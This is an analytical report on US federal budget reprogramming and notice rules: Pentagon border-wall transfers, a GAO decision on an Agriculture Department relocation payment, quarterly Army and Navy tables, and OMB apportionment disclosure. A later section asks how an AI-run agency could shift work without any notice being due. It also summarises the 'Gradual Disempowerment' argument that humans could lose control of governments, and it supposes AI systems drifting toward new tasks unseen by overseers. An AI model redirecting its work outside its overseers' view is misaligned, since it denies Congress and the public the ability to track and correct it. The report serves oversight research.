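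The Pentagon published a form for each of the three transfers. It called the transfers "Support for DHS Counter-Drug Activity" because it was relying on a law that lets the military support the Department of Homeland Security's work against drug trafficking. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* for a separate fiscal year 2026 transfer moved $4.26 million from its counter-drug account to the Army, and the Pentagon classed that transfer as internal.

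The Pentagon labeled the border transfers only "reprogramming action", without a specific type, which it had not done with any completed action since at least fiscal year 1999. McGarry concluded that the transfers met the Pentagon's own criteria for prior approval because they used general transfer authority and exceeded the thresholds, but the Pentagon did not ask for approval.

The public could learn the dates, the amounts and the legal authority the Pentagon claimed from the paperwork. These details were valuable and allowed McGarry to show that the Pentagon had departed from its usual procedure. But nobody needed the forms to discover the new activity, because the White House had publicized its plans for border money on February 15, 2019, more than five weeks before the first transfer.

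On March 26, a day after the first transfer, the Democratic chairs of the House Armed Services Committee and the House defense appropriations subcommittee wrote to deny the "request". One of them, Pete Visclosky, complained that Congress had not appropriated the money for "the activities described in the reprogramming". The Pentagon made the second transfer six weeks later.

The House then voted to prohibit such transfers and to cut the combined allowance from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. Neither change became law, mainly because congressional leaders and the White House had agreed in a wider budget deal to preserve existing transfer authority. Congress did lower the approval threshold to $10 million for most Pentagon spending. Two months later, the Pentagon made the third and largest transfer.

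The lower threshold was unlikely to stop such transfers. All three were far above the old thresholds too, and the Pentagon follows the approval requirement as a matter of regulation and custom but does not consider it legally binding. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing a law, so a committee veto over reprogramming would probably fail in court. Lawsuits over the barrier money were still under way when McGarry wrote.

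Disclosure had more effect when the Pentagon waited for the committees' answer. In fiscal year 2019, it asked them to approve 13 other actions worth $5.9 billion, and they approved $4.5 billion. They refused some of the money in four of the requests, including those for the new Air Force One and a deployment of forces to the Middle East command. A notice gives Congress a chance to object, but the objection works only if the agency accepts it or Congress passes a law.

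### A $169,655 transfer at the Agriculture Department

On August 9, 2018, the Agriculture Department announced that it would move most employees of two research agencies out of the Washington area. One was the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food. The other was the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which had a special $6 million appropriation for relocation and renovation. The same day, the department sent letters about the plan to the House and Senate agriculture appropriations subcommittees.

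On October 22, the department committed $339,310.60 to a contractor that would help it choose a new location for the two agencies. Each agency paid half, $169,655.30, by transferring money to the Office of the Secretary. The following June, the department announced that both would move to the Kansas City region.

The notice rule, section 717(a) of the department's 2018 appropriations act, barred the department from using a transfer or reprogramming to relocate "an office or employees" unless it notified the appropriations committees and received their approval at least 30 days in advance. The relocation trigger had no minimum amount, which mattered because the Economic Research Service's share, only 0.2 percent of its $86.8 million appropriation, would have fallen below most dollar thresholds.

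GAO's *Department of Agriculture* (2023) reached different conclusions about the two halves of the payment:

- The National Institute of Food and Agriculture's half was lawful. It came from the 2018 act, the August letters covered it, and the money had no expiration date, so the notice remained valid in the new fiscal year.
- The Economic Research Service's half broke the law. It came from a stopgap act that Congress passed on September 28, about 50 days after the letters. The stopgap act carried section 717(a) forward, and the department had not sent a notice for the new money.

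The department argued that one notice should be enough, since Congress had included some version of section 717 in its appropriations for 23 years. GAO disagreed, reasoning that a permanent "blanket" notice would make it harder for Congress to oversee each year's money. It also decided that the approval requirement had no legal effect under *Chadha*, but that the notice requirement was still binding. Since *Lincoln v. Vigil*, courts usually won't review how an agency divides a lump sum, but GAO could decide this case because Congress had put the condition in the act itself.

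Without the notice, the Economic Research Service's money was not legally available for the transfer. The department had therefore violated the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits agencies from spending money they don't have, and GAO told it to report the violation.

GAO issued the decision on August 15, 2023, almost four years and ten months after the department signed the contract. Three members of Congress had asked for it in May 2022. GAO still could not determine exactly when the Economic Research Service had paid, because the agreement it received was unsigned and undated.

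This case is a poor example of budget records exposing hidden activity, because the department had announced the relocation in a press release and the committees had received letters describing the search for a site. The missing notice concerned which year's money would pay for half of a contract. GAO's decision clarified the law for later cases but came more than four years after the department chose Kansas City.

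Three and a half years passed between this transfer and the request for a decision. If an agency made a similar mistake with its 2025 or 2026 money, the public might not hear about it for several years.

### The active Army's $57 billion account

The forms and decisions above concern moves that somebody singled out. The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Budget Execution Quarter Report* (2026) instead lists every line in twelve military operating accounts as of March 31, 2026, with the enacted amount, changes above and below the reprogramming threshold, and obligations. Outsiders can see small moves here sooner than in the Pentagon's annual report on them.

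Congress provided $57.3 billion for the active Army's main operating account. By the end of March, the Army had recorded $634.9 million of above-threshold changes, equal to 1.1 percent of the account:

- $426.0 million for environmental restoration
- $167.9 million for force readiness operations support
- $41.0 million for other personnel support

All three are increases, and no other line in the account shows a matching decrease, so the money must have come from outside the account. These were transfers, not reprogrammings, in the ordinary sense of the terms.

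The largest transfer brought the Army cleanup money from separate accounts and did not change the Army's work. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* (2025) for the first months of the fiscal year moved $137.5 million to the Army "only for execution of approved environmental restoration activities". The form originally covered $366.9 million for all the services, but someone crossed out the Air Force's $111.5 million and marked it "not implemented". Congress also gets separate quarterly figures on the cleanup accounts, in a briefing that the Department of War (2026) estimated would cost about $220.

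The other two increases are harder to interpret. The above-threshold column combines prior-approval, internal and letter actions, so a reader can't tell from the table whether the Army was doing something new with the $167.9 million. In the same report, Special Operations Command footnoted a $5.3 million increase with the number and date of the form and explained that the money came from the counter-drug program. If every increase had a footnote like that, a reader could look up the form.

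The active Army recorded no below-threshold moves. Timing may largely explain this. McGarry notes that Congress normally bars the Pentagon from reprogramming, except in emergencies, until the Pentagon has sent the committees its baseline report. The letters with the 2026 baseline are dated March 4, so the Army had less than four weeks to make and record ordinary moves before the table's cutoff. Nine of the twelve accounts show no below-threshold changes.

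### Small changes in the Army Reserve

The Army Reserve is one of the three accounts that do show them. Its budget is much smaller, at $3.3 billion enacted, and it moved $13.8 million among six lines. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Army Reserve line | Enacted | Below-threshold change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower management | 7.186 | +4.227 | +59% |
| Administration | 16.798 | +5.006 | +30% |
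| Land forces systems readiness | 23.783 | +4.467 | +19% |
| Other personnel support | 46.037 | +0.072 | +0.2% |
| Theater level assets | 145.390 | −4.850 | −3% |
| Echelons above brigade | 694.375 | −8.922 | −1% |

The last two lines pay for larger military units and for forces that support a whole region. The Army Reserve took about 1 percent from one and 3 percent from the other, enough to increase the manpower management line by more than half. None of the changes came close to the Pentagon's $15 million threshold. A civilian agency under section 505 would have had to notify Congress before adding more than about $359,000 to a line the size of manpower management.

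The table doesn't show whether the 59 percent increase reflects a major change in activity. The Army Reserve might have hired people to do new work, or it might have underestimated its existing costs. The second explanation is plausible because the Reserve had already obligated $6.8 million, or 95 percent of the line's original amount, by March 31, halfway through the fiscal year. The extra money may have kept an existing office running until September.

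The active Army's base operations line had $10.26 billion, more than three times the Army Reserve's entire account. The $4.2 million increase that looks large in manpower management would be 0.04 percent of base operations. The Army could shift $1 billion from one base service to another within the line without changing any figure in the table.

Congress provided $430.9 million less for that line than the President had requested, so something in the Army's plans must have changed. The Army had to reduce its planned spending on bases by 4 percent, find savings or expect to move money in later. The table shows the cut in the total and the $5.2 billion the Army had committed by the end of March, but not which services the Army reduced.

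The Army's classified line reveals just as little, with $2.18 billion and no reprogramming in either column. Comparing that line alone with the request is misleading, because another part of the table has $218.0 million, with no expiration date, for Army classified programs. Together, the two amounts are $12.5 million above the request, although the line alone makes it look as if Congress cut $205.5 million.

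### Two entries that don't add up

The reprogramming columns in the quarterly report don't explain some of its figures. The Navy's below-threshold column includes a $16.0 million addition to space systems and surveillance, which exceeds the $15 million threshold. Below-threshold changes also added a net $18.8 million to the Navy's operating forces budget activity, so the Navy's figures exceed the threshold whether it applies to lines or to budget activities.

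Moves of money within one account should also cancel out, as the Army Reserve's do. But the Navy's below-threshold changes add $23.1 million to its main operating account, and the report doesn't show where the money came from. The Navy may have put an entry in the wrong column or recorded money that came from another account. This looks more like a reporting problem than evidence that the Navy broke the rules, but an outsider can't be sure from the table.

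The President requested nothing for the Air Force's Junior ROTC line, which funds a program for high school students, and Congress provided $5.0 million. By March 31, the Air Force had committed $48.8 million, almost ten times that amount, yet both reprogramming columns were blank.

Lines generally aren't legally binding, so this doesn't by itself mean that the Air Force overspent its appropriation. The Air Force may have budgeted for the program under another line while its accounting system continued to charge the old one, in which case students and instructors would have noticed no difference. But the reprogramming columns would have looked the same if the Air Force had decided to expand the program tenfold, because the discrepancy appears only in the obligations column.

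### Classified changes

The Pentagon publishes forms even for some classified transfers. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming and Transfer Action* (2026), dated July 17, moved $23.8 million among defense-wide accounts for operations, research and procurement. The explanation for each entry is that the details are classified, but the form also includes the sentence "This action does change the purpose for which the funds were originally appropriated."

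Taken literally, the sentence about purpose is a rare official statement that money has gone to a different purpose, and it contradicts the form's "internal" label. But the official who drafted it may have left out the word "not." The form is unreliable elsewhere too, since it is marked "No" on whether it includes a transfer but uses $23.8 million of general transfer authority.

The Department of War's *Reprogramming Action* for another classified Air Force program is clearer. The Pentagon asked to move $111.5 million for a "new start", meaning a program that Congress had not already funded. This form is also labeled internal, even though a new start normally requires prior approval. An official crossed out the original total, replaced it with $91.5 million and added the note "source denied by Congress". The committees had apparently refused to let the Pentagon take $20 million from an Air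 Force procurement account.

The notice clearly changed the outcome here. The committees presumably knew what the program was, but the public knows only that the Air Force started a new program in fiscal year 2026, how much money the Pentagon moved to it, and that Congress objected to one of the sources of that money.

### Did the work change, or only the money?

| Record | Amount | Did it show new work? |
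|---|---|---|
| Border-barrier transfers | $6.3 billion | Yes, but the White House had already publicized the plan |
| Agriculture Department relocation | $339,311 | Yes, but the department announced it the day it told Congress |
| Classified new start | $91.5 million | Yes, without a description |
| Classified move of July 2026 | $23.8 million | Possibly, without a description |
| Army environmental restoration | $426.0 million | No, the money changed accounts for the same work |
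| Army Reserve small moves | $13.8 million | No, only new amounts for existing lines |
| Air Force Junior ROTC | $43.8 million above the enacted amount | No, and it showed no reprogramming either |

The records described new work in two of the seven cases. In a third, they showed that a new program existed, but its content was secret. The fourth, the July 2026 form, is too ambiguous to count with confidence. The other three showed only changes in money, and the Junior ROTC record omitted even the source of the money.

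Seven cases can't establish a general rate, especially since two became well known because of political disputes. McGarry's figures are a better guide to the Pentagon as a whole, and they suggest that fewer than a third of its published actions involved a new use that the Pentagon itself had chosen. Neither source can show how often agencies redirect work within a single line, because they would not have to file a form for such a change.

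## Could an AI-run agency change what it does without a notice being due?

Under most current rules, an agency could change what it does without a notice being due once its AI systems were in place, because giving those systems different work at no extra cost would probably not require one. Replacing staff with AI systems would probably require at least one notice, and moving money between budget lines would soon cross a notification threshold.

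A hypothetical lump-sum account of $800 million has eight lines of $100 million each and falls under the rule that covers the Department of Homeland Security. In the department's 2026 act, Congress kept the dollar and percentage limits of the 2023 rule but increased the notice the department must give from 15 days to 30.

### Moving money between lines

Under those limits, a $100 million line can gain up to $5 million and lose just under $10 million without notice. The most the agency can move depends on how many lines gain:

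| Lines that gain | Most they can take | Lines that lose | Most they can give up | Most that can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 million | 4 | Just under $40 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $25 million | 3 | Just under $30 million | $25 million |
| 6 | $30 million | 2 | Just under $20 million | Just under $20 million |
| 7 | $35 million | 1 | Just under $10 million | Just under $10 million |

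The agency could move at most $25 million, or 3.1 percent of the account, without a notice being due. Five lines would gain $5 million each, and the other three would lose about $8.3 million each. At $160,000 per employee, $25 million would pay for about 156 people, but only about 31 in each of the five lines. Under the stricter section 505 rule for the Commerce Department and related agencies, the agency could move only $3.5 million, or 0.4 percent of the same account.

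The rule has no running total of moves, so an agency might use AI systems to split a large move into dozens of small ones with little effort. But the department's monthly report to the committees lists obligations by line, so repeated moves into one line would eventually appear in it, though perhaps only after the agency had committed the money.

### Moving money inside a line

Shifts inside a line have no dollar limit, so only the triggers that don't depend on the amount moved could require a notice.

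Suppose one of the eight lines pays for the claims checking in the earlier example, where automation cut the staff from 500 to 200 and moved $48 million from salaries to AI contracts. The staff cut is 60 percent, above the 10 percent limit. Although the money stayed in one line, the staffing trigger probably applies, because the 2026 act sets a staffing baseline for each line. If every line in the account had 500 employees, 300 departures would be only 7.5 percent of the account's staff, but the agency would still have to give notice.

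An agency could avoid the trigger by making the change more slowly. The baseline is the first staffing report of each fiscal year, so the agency could cut just under 10 percent of the line's staff every year without crossing the limit. At that rate, 500 employees would become fewer than 200 in nine years. The object-class tables would probably still show the shift from salaries to contracts, but no notice would draw attention to it.

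Whether buying an AI system also sets off the contracting-out trigger probably depends on the arrangement:

- A company runs the system and charges a fee for each claim it checks. This closely resembles hiring the company's clerks, so the trigger should apply.
- The agency licenses software, and its remaining employees run it and review the results. The agency could argue that its employees still do the work with a better tool.
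- The agency's own engineers build the system and run it on computers the agency owns. No company has taken over the work, so the trigger probably does not apply.

The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave this information. The trigger would apply to fewer than 72 percent of these uses, because developing a system under contract is different from doing the agency's work under contract.

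The contracting-out trigger would also rarely apply after the changeover, because it covers only work that federal employees "presently" do or that the President's budget assigned to them. If the agency later gave the company's system a task that no employee had ever done or expected to do, that would not count as contracting out.

Under a separate rule, the department must tell the appropriations committees at least three full business days before it awards a contract worth more than $2 million. For 2026, Congress lowered that threshold from $4 million, according to Painter. A $48 million AI contract would qualify, but the notice has to include only the amount, the fiscal year of the funds, the type of contract and the account, so the committees might have to ask what the system would do.

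They might not receive a report on the trial period either. The department's pilot-program reports don't have to cover testing or initial deployment under an information technology contract, which is how an agency would probably try out a company's AI system. The administration asked Congress to drop the reports altogether in 2026, and Congress refused.

Even with these gaps, the changeover would be easy to notice. The agency would probably have to send one notice about staff and another about the contract, and its monthly staffing reports would show the departures.

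### Redirecting effort with no new spending

In the earlier example, the agency later had its systems spend half their time searching for old overpayments. The table shows the same budget line from the first staff cuts through that change and afterward.

| Step | What happens to the money | Notice under the Homeland Security rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 300 of 500 employees | $48 million leaves salaries | Yes, for the staff cut |
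| Sign a $48 million AI contract | The same $48 million goes to a company | Yes, for the contract, and possibly for contracting out |
| Give the systems' time to old overpayments, in part or in full | Nothing changes | Probably not |
| Buy a quarter more computing by cutting staff again | $17 million leaves salaries | Yes, because about 106 of the remaining 200 employees would have to go |

The agency still pays the same company the same amount after the task changes, so it would be hard to say that it had reprogrammed any funds.

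The committees could complain that this change is a reprogramming, but the agency would probably win the argument. Riccard and Fiorentino quote a GAO definition that describes reprogramming as shifting funds to use them "for purposes other than those contemplated at the time of appropriation". If Congress expected the agency to check new claims, then paying the same bill for a search of old ones could fit that description. But the definition requires a shift of funds, and here the funds have not moved. The agency could add that overpayments are part of the same benefit program.

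Without notice, the agency could move at most $25 million between lines. But if it had automated all eight lines in the same way, each would have $68 million in contracts, much of it for AI, and the agency could redirect up to $544 million of contracted work without changing any line's spending. A legally binding table, like the one for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's $2.2 billion operating account, would not prevent this.

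### When does redirected work become a new function?

One clause in section 503 of the 2026 act comes close to covering this situation. The section bars the department from using a reprogramming to create unapproved lines or "any new function or requirement within any program, project, or activity", even if it sends a notice.

The clause is useful because it covers work inside a line. But it still applies only to a reprogramming of funds, which leaves the agency with the same defense as before. Section 503 also doesn't define "function". Some changes to the claims-checking systems would be easier to classify than others:

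- The systems check the largest claims first instead of the oldest. This changes the agency's priorities, and few people would call it a new function.
- The systems spend half their time on old overpayments. The program and the records are the same, but the result is now a demand for repayment instead of a decision on a claim. If the budget justification had never mentioned recovering money, the committees could reasonably call this new.
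- The systems search claimants' records for immigration violations. This is a new function in any ordinary sense, and it probably falls outside the purpose of the appropriation as well.

A gradual change would be harder to judge. If the systems spent another 5 percent of their time on old overpayments each month, that work would take up half their time after ten months, and no single month would clearly mark the start of a new function. An AI system can also take on new work without the agency creating an office, appointing a manager or rewriting job descriptions, as it usually does when people take on new work. Under section 505, reorganizing or renaming an office can itself require notice.

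The people affected would notice some changes more easily than others. People who received repayment demands would know quickly, and claimants might notice longer waits. When the Indian Health Service ended its children's program, the families knew because their children stopped receiving treatment. But an agency does some work that outsiders never see, such as choosing which files to inspect or analyzing data for other officials. If its systems changed how they ranked files for inspection, the people affected would have no easy way to tell.

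The company that runs the systems might notice that the agency was using them differently, but it would have little reason to tell Congress. Congress would then depend on the officials who decide whether to send a notice, and in an AI-run agency they might know little beyond what they had read in the systems' own summaries.

### What AI changes

Agencies staffed by people have the same legal freedom, but AI makes it easier to change an agency's tasks and harder for outsiders to detect the change.

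One reason is that pay is a rough guide to human effort. An examiner can work only so many hours, so an agency that wants much more work must hire people, pay overtime or drop something else. Outsiders can compare staffing with caseloads and ask about any mismatch. A contract for AI systems gives them no comparable limit, because the same payment can cover very different amounts of work.

Falling prices make this problem worse. Suppose the AI contracts cost $68 million a year, and the price of the computing for each claim falls by half. The agency could then check as many claims as before for $34 million and spend the other $34 million on a new task. If the price fell by 90 percent, the old work would cost $6.8 million, leaving $61.2 million. In both cases the agency could report the same spending and the same number of completed claims. Outsiders would lose one of their better clues, which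 is that a large new task normally slows down the old one when the human staff is fixed.

How quickly prices will fall is uncertain. Brookings describes the cost of AI innovation as unpredictable and notes that agencies begin preparing their budgets 18 months before the fiscal year starts. The effect of lower prices also depends on the contract. If the agency pays for each use, lower prices would reduce its bill unless it added work, and the unspent money would be visible. If it pays a fixed price for a set amount of computing, the company might keep the savings.

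AI systems can also change tasks much faster than people. An agency that reassigns 300 examiners has to train them and give their unfinished cases to someone else, which could take months. The agency could give an AI system new instructions in an afternoon and restore the old ones three weeks later. Even a monthly report on the system's work might miss the change if it described only what the system was doing on the last day of the month.

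Finally, fewer people would know enough to object. Before automation, 500 employees in the claims line would know roughly what it did, and any of them could complain to a manager, an inspector general or a member of Congress. Most employees never report anything, but a large change is hard to hide from everyone who has to carry it out. After automation there would be 200 employees, and perhaps only a few of them would see the instructions that set the systems' priorities.

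### Signatures, the purpose statute and logs

Officials still have to approve contracts and other obligations, whoever does the daily work. This is a real check on the changeover, since someone must sign the $48 million contract, but a weak one on what the systems do later. An official who approves the company's monthly invoice sees the amount due, and under a fixed-price contract that amount is the same whatever the systems worked on.

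The purpose statute still applies, and an agency cannot excuse unlawful spending by saying that an AI system made the choice. But the statute doesn't restrict changes within the appropriation's purpose, and it restrains an agency only if someone discovers the violation.

The best reply is that an AI-run agency could be more transparent than a human one, because an AI system can record every file it opens, when it opened it and which instructions it was following. Few employees keep records that detailed, and a time sheet might show only eight hours of "claims processing". With complete logs, an auditor could find the day the systems started on old overpayments and count the files they opened.

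Brookings warns that even an AI system's developers may not fully understand how it reaches its decisions. That is a serious problem for someone contesting a denied benefit, but less of one for an overseer who wants to know what the system worked on and needs only a count of its tasks. The overseer's larger problem is getting the logs, because none of the notice rules discussed so far requires an agency to send them to Congress. Agencies have been slow to provide even simpler information. According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details about how the agency was managing their risks.

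### How automated are federal agencies in 2026?

Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases". The latest, for 2025, list about 3,600. They exclude the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings says they also omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort launched in 2025.

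Even the growth rate is uncertain. Brookings and FedScoop report that the number of federal AI uses rose about 70 percent from 2024 to 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105 percent rise, from 1,757 to 3,611. The estimates share the same 2025 total but start from different 2024 counts. Brookings' percentage implies roughly 2,140 uses in 2024, and 1,757 may be an earlier count that was missing late submissions.

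Some of the growth comes from better reporting. The count of AI uses at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) rose from 18 to 425, and the agency's spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected broader reporting of research projects, not a major change in how NASA used AI.

In a separate count, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies' uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Their total AI uses nearly doubled to 1,110 over the same period.

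But most of the uses in the latest inventories were at an early stage. Of those whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were still in preparation or being piloted, according to Brookings. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired another 9 percent. If both figures are shares of the same total, about 30 percent were in regular operation.

The best available sign of AI making decisions is the "high-impact" label, which applies when an agency uses AI as the principal basis for certain important decisions or actions. Agencies gave it to 445 uses, or 12 percent of the total. The true number could be higher. Agencies decided that another 110 uses that would normally get the label did not qualify, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow".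 Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether a system that advises a person is the principal basis for that person's decision.

The Social Security Administration, whose work resembles the hypothetical claims line, reported 17 uses that support benefits processing or services to the public. The inventories don't give the share of claims that each system handles or how often employees overrule it. A count of uses therefore can't show how much of an agency AI runs, because an agency with one system that decided every claim would list fewer uses than a far less automated agency with 50 chatbots.

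On this evidence, AI supports a growing amount of federal work, but no agency in the inventories appears to be AI-run. These sources also don't document any case of AI systems moving an agency to different work within a lump sum. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the inventories list systems and their purposes, and a system could divide its time differently without any change to its entry.

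In the closest example, officials chose the new work and used AI to help do it. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the President's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. FedScoop found the tools in the AI inventory, which in this case showed new work inside an agency's existing operations.

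### What researchers of gradual disempowerment claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, treats automation of this kind as part of a much larger risk that humans will lose control of society bit by bit, without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, governments serve people partly because they need citizens' taxes, soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and officials who use their judgment when they apply the law. If AI systems took over most of this work, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, even if nobody planned it.

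Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate anyway, because AI could lower costs, help them compete with other countries and give leaders more predictable control. In the milder outcome they describe, people still vote and politicians still hold office, but the politicians rely on AI systems for guidance on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards still meet, but may need other AI systems to understand the decisions they review. In the extreme outcome, the state becomes hostile to human involvement.

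Budget records can test only a small part of this argument, namely whether formal control can continue after overseers lose track of the work. The $800 million account suggests that it can. Officials could sign every contract, send every required notice and keep spending to every amount in the committees' table while the systems in all eight lines did something new.

The same records could not show who or what caused the change. A cabinet secretary might have ordered it, or the systems might have drifted toward it while pursuing a poorly chosen target. The committees would need very different remedies for these two cases. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not build their own power bases or resist orders as human officials sometimes do. An AI-run agency could therefore give its political leaders more power over its work.

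Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, in describing this kind of scenario, include feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore resistance that would slow it down, such as political conflict and organized opposition. He argues that technology can make a change possible, but people still decide whether to make it. He thinks events are unlikely to unfold as smoothly as the scenario suggests, though he doesn't dismiss the danger.

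The history of federal budgeting partly supports him. A union sued when the Labor Department gave a retraining program no money, and families sued when the Indian Health Service stopped treating their children, though both eventually lost. In 2026 Congress required notice of smaller Homeland Security contracts and refused to drop the reports on pilot programs. Brookings also found that low public trust, cautious agency cultures and a shortage of skilled staff were slowing the adoption of AI.

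Congress can also steer agencies toward autonomous systems. According to Painter, the same 2026 act barred Customs and Border Protection from using certain money to buy border surveillance systems that are not autonomous.

Jedlička's objection is strongest for the changeover to AI, when employees lose their jobs and the committees receive notices. It is weaker for later changes in the agency's work, because the union and the families could object only after learning what the agency had done. But Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whatever its actual effects. Even a false rumor that an agency's systems had taken on new work could lead to a congressional hearing, and the agency's budget records would not show whether the rumor was true.

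## Which other records or reporting rules would show a change of effort?

No federal budget record shows how an agency divides its staff time and machine time, but an outsider can compare the available records and look for inconsistencies. The apportionment is a good record to start with because it is public and OMB issues a new version when the amounts change.

### One apportionment, line by line

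OMB apportions money to itself as well as to other agencies. OpenOMB's *Office of Management and Budget* reproduces online the fourth version of OMB's own apportionment for fiscal year 2025 and is short enough to read in full.

| Line | What it covers | Third version | Fourth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Appropriation | $129,000,000 | $129,000,000 |
| 1740 | Expected collections and reimbursements | $15,000,000 | $15,500,000 |
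| 1920 | Total available | $144,000,000 | $144,500,000 |
| 6001 | Released for the first quarter | $65,308,000 | $65,308,000 |
| 6002 | Released for the second quarter | $18,603,800 | $18,603,800 |
| 6003 | Released for the third quarter | $60,088,200 | $60,088,200 |
| 6004 | Released for the fourth quarter | $0 | $500,000 |
| 6190 | Total released | $144,000,000 | $144,500,000 |

Lines that start with 1 list the money available, and lines that start with 6 show how OMB released it. The only change between the versions is an extra $500,000 that the office expected to collect and could use in the fourth quarter. A footnote lists the sources of such collections, including computer support, staff on loan and travel that other agencies pay for. The third version had the same footnote, so the footnote doesn't explain the extra money.

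The quarterly amounts are very uneven, probably because Congress did not enact full-year funding until March 2025. The document does not list amounts by activity, so OMB could have moved half its budget examiners to reviewing regulations without changing any figure in it.

A bigger account doesn't necessarily have a finer breakdown. OpenOMB's *Operation and Maintenance, Air Force*, also for 2025, lists $68.0 billion released by OMB. Half of it, $34.2 billion, is on one line called "Lump Sum (Parent)", and most of the rest is divided by quarter.

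The apportionment's footnotes are more useful here. They list nine transfers into the account, which add up to the $419.1 million on the two main lines for incoming transfers, and cite eight Pentagon actions by number. The Pentagon's quarterly execution report mostly lacks such references, so an outsider could use the footnotes to find the right forms.

The line number can also indicate whether the purpose of transferred money has changed. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Appendix F—Format of SF 132, SF 133, Schedule P, and SBR* (2025), an agency that receives another account's leftover money records it on line 1011 if the purpose has not changed and on line 1121 if a law changed the purpose. The Air Force had $98.8 million on line 1011 and $320.3 million on line 1121. But line 1121 also covers transfers of new appropriations, and the footnotes cite that year's stopgap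 laws, so the $320.3 million is not evidence of a new purpose.

The SF 133, a monthly report on each account, shows how fast an agency is spending. An agency that had committed 90 percent of its annual money by March, or only 10 percent, would need to explain why. But of OMB's four standard reports on an account, only the program and financing schedule in the President's budget lists obligations by program activity, and it comes out once a year.

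### The fight over publication

The public has had regular access to apportionments only since July 2022. In that year's appropriations act, Congress required OMB to post them, and it made the requirement permanent in the next one. As the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted, the law also covers footnotes, and the official who approves an apportionment must give a written reason for them.

OMB took the site down around March 24, 2025, and told Congress that it would stop publishing. In April, two watchdog groups sued, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Protect Democracy, which runs OpenOMB. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled for them on July 21, with Judge Emmet Sullivan writing that the officials were "required to stop violating the law".

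OMB appealed, and the appeals court paused the order for about two weeks while it considered a longer delay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget* records that the court refused the longer delay on August 9 and gave OMB until August 15 to restore the database and release what it had withheld. By then the public had been unable to see new apportionments for almost five months.

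A second dispute concerned spend plans, which set out how an agency will use an account's money. OMB had begun to write footnotes that required agencies to follow these plans, but it did not publish the plans. On January 28, 2026, Sullivan ordered OMB to disclose any plan that a legally binding footnote refers to. He found that at least 131 of the 2,245 apportionments OMB approved between March 24 and September 5, 2025 had such plans. That is 5.8 percent, up from less than 0.25 percent before March 2025.

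The main appeal was still before the D.C. Circuit in August 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB*. OMB remains under the court's order to publish in the meantime. As the plaintiffs summarize it in Public Citizen's *Brief for Appellees* (2026), OMB argues that the groups have no right to sue and that the disclosure duty interferes with the President's constitutional responsibility to carry out the laws. The groups reply that the disclosure duty is one of those laws.

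The outcome matters for any future reporting rule. If OMB won on the first point, outsiders might be unable to enforce a publication requirement even when an agency openly ignored it. If OMB won on the second, an agency could try the same argument against a law requiring it to publish its use of AI systems.

### What spend plans add

OMB has continued to use spend plans. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counts 182 apportionments for fiscal year 2026 that incorporated a spend plan, including 38 at the Department of Health and Human Services and 36 at the Department of Education. The count includes each version of an apportionment, so one account can appear several times.

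Protect Democracy, a party to the lawsuit, regards these footnotes as an abuse because OMB can use a plan to withhold money that Congress provided. In its example, an account has $510 million but the approved plan covers only $232 million, so the agency may spend only the smaller amount. Officials who exceed it risk penalties under the Antideficiency Act. Readers can check the count against the published documents, but courts would have to decide whether each plan is unlawful.

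In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against OMB's use of binding footnotes to put new conditions on education research money. According to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026), OMB had relied on a single sentence mentioning footnotes in a spending law, and the judge did not think that sentence gave OMB such sweeping power.

A published spend plan could be the best document available during the year for following an agency's work. It can divide money that the apportionment lists as a single sum, and a revised plan would show what the agency now intends to do differently. But Sullivan's order covers only plans tied to binding footnotes. If courts strike down those footnotes, OMB might go back to approving plans privately. Congress also requires some plans directly, such as the operating plan it wanted from the Bureau of Labor Statistics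 in 2020, but those go to the committees and may never become public.

### A procedure for an outsider

These records can be checked against one another in four steps.

1. Fix the baseline. Save the committees' table, the agency's budget justification and the first full-year apportionment before anyone revises them. Copy the list of lines as well as the amounts, in case the agency later renames or merges some. For an account that carries money over from the previous year, check the opening balance, which should match the closing balance in the September SF 133 and in the President's budget.

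2. Compare enacted with current amounts. Go through each new version of the apportionment and look for transfers, new footnotes and money that OMB has set aside. A difference proves that the amount available has changed, or that OMB has changed the conditions on it. It doesn't prove that the work has changed. Small gaps between an apportionment and the SF 133 mean very little, because OMB lets agencies round some lines up.

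3. Compare estimates with actuals. When the next President's budget comes out, compare the agency's earlier estimate for each program activity and object class with what it committed. A large gap shows that the plan was wrong or that the agency departed from it. The gap may also come from new accounting codes, as it probably did at the Department of Veterans Affairs, so look for a matching change in another line or code.

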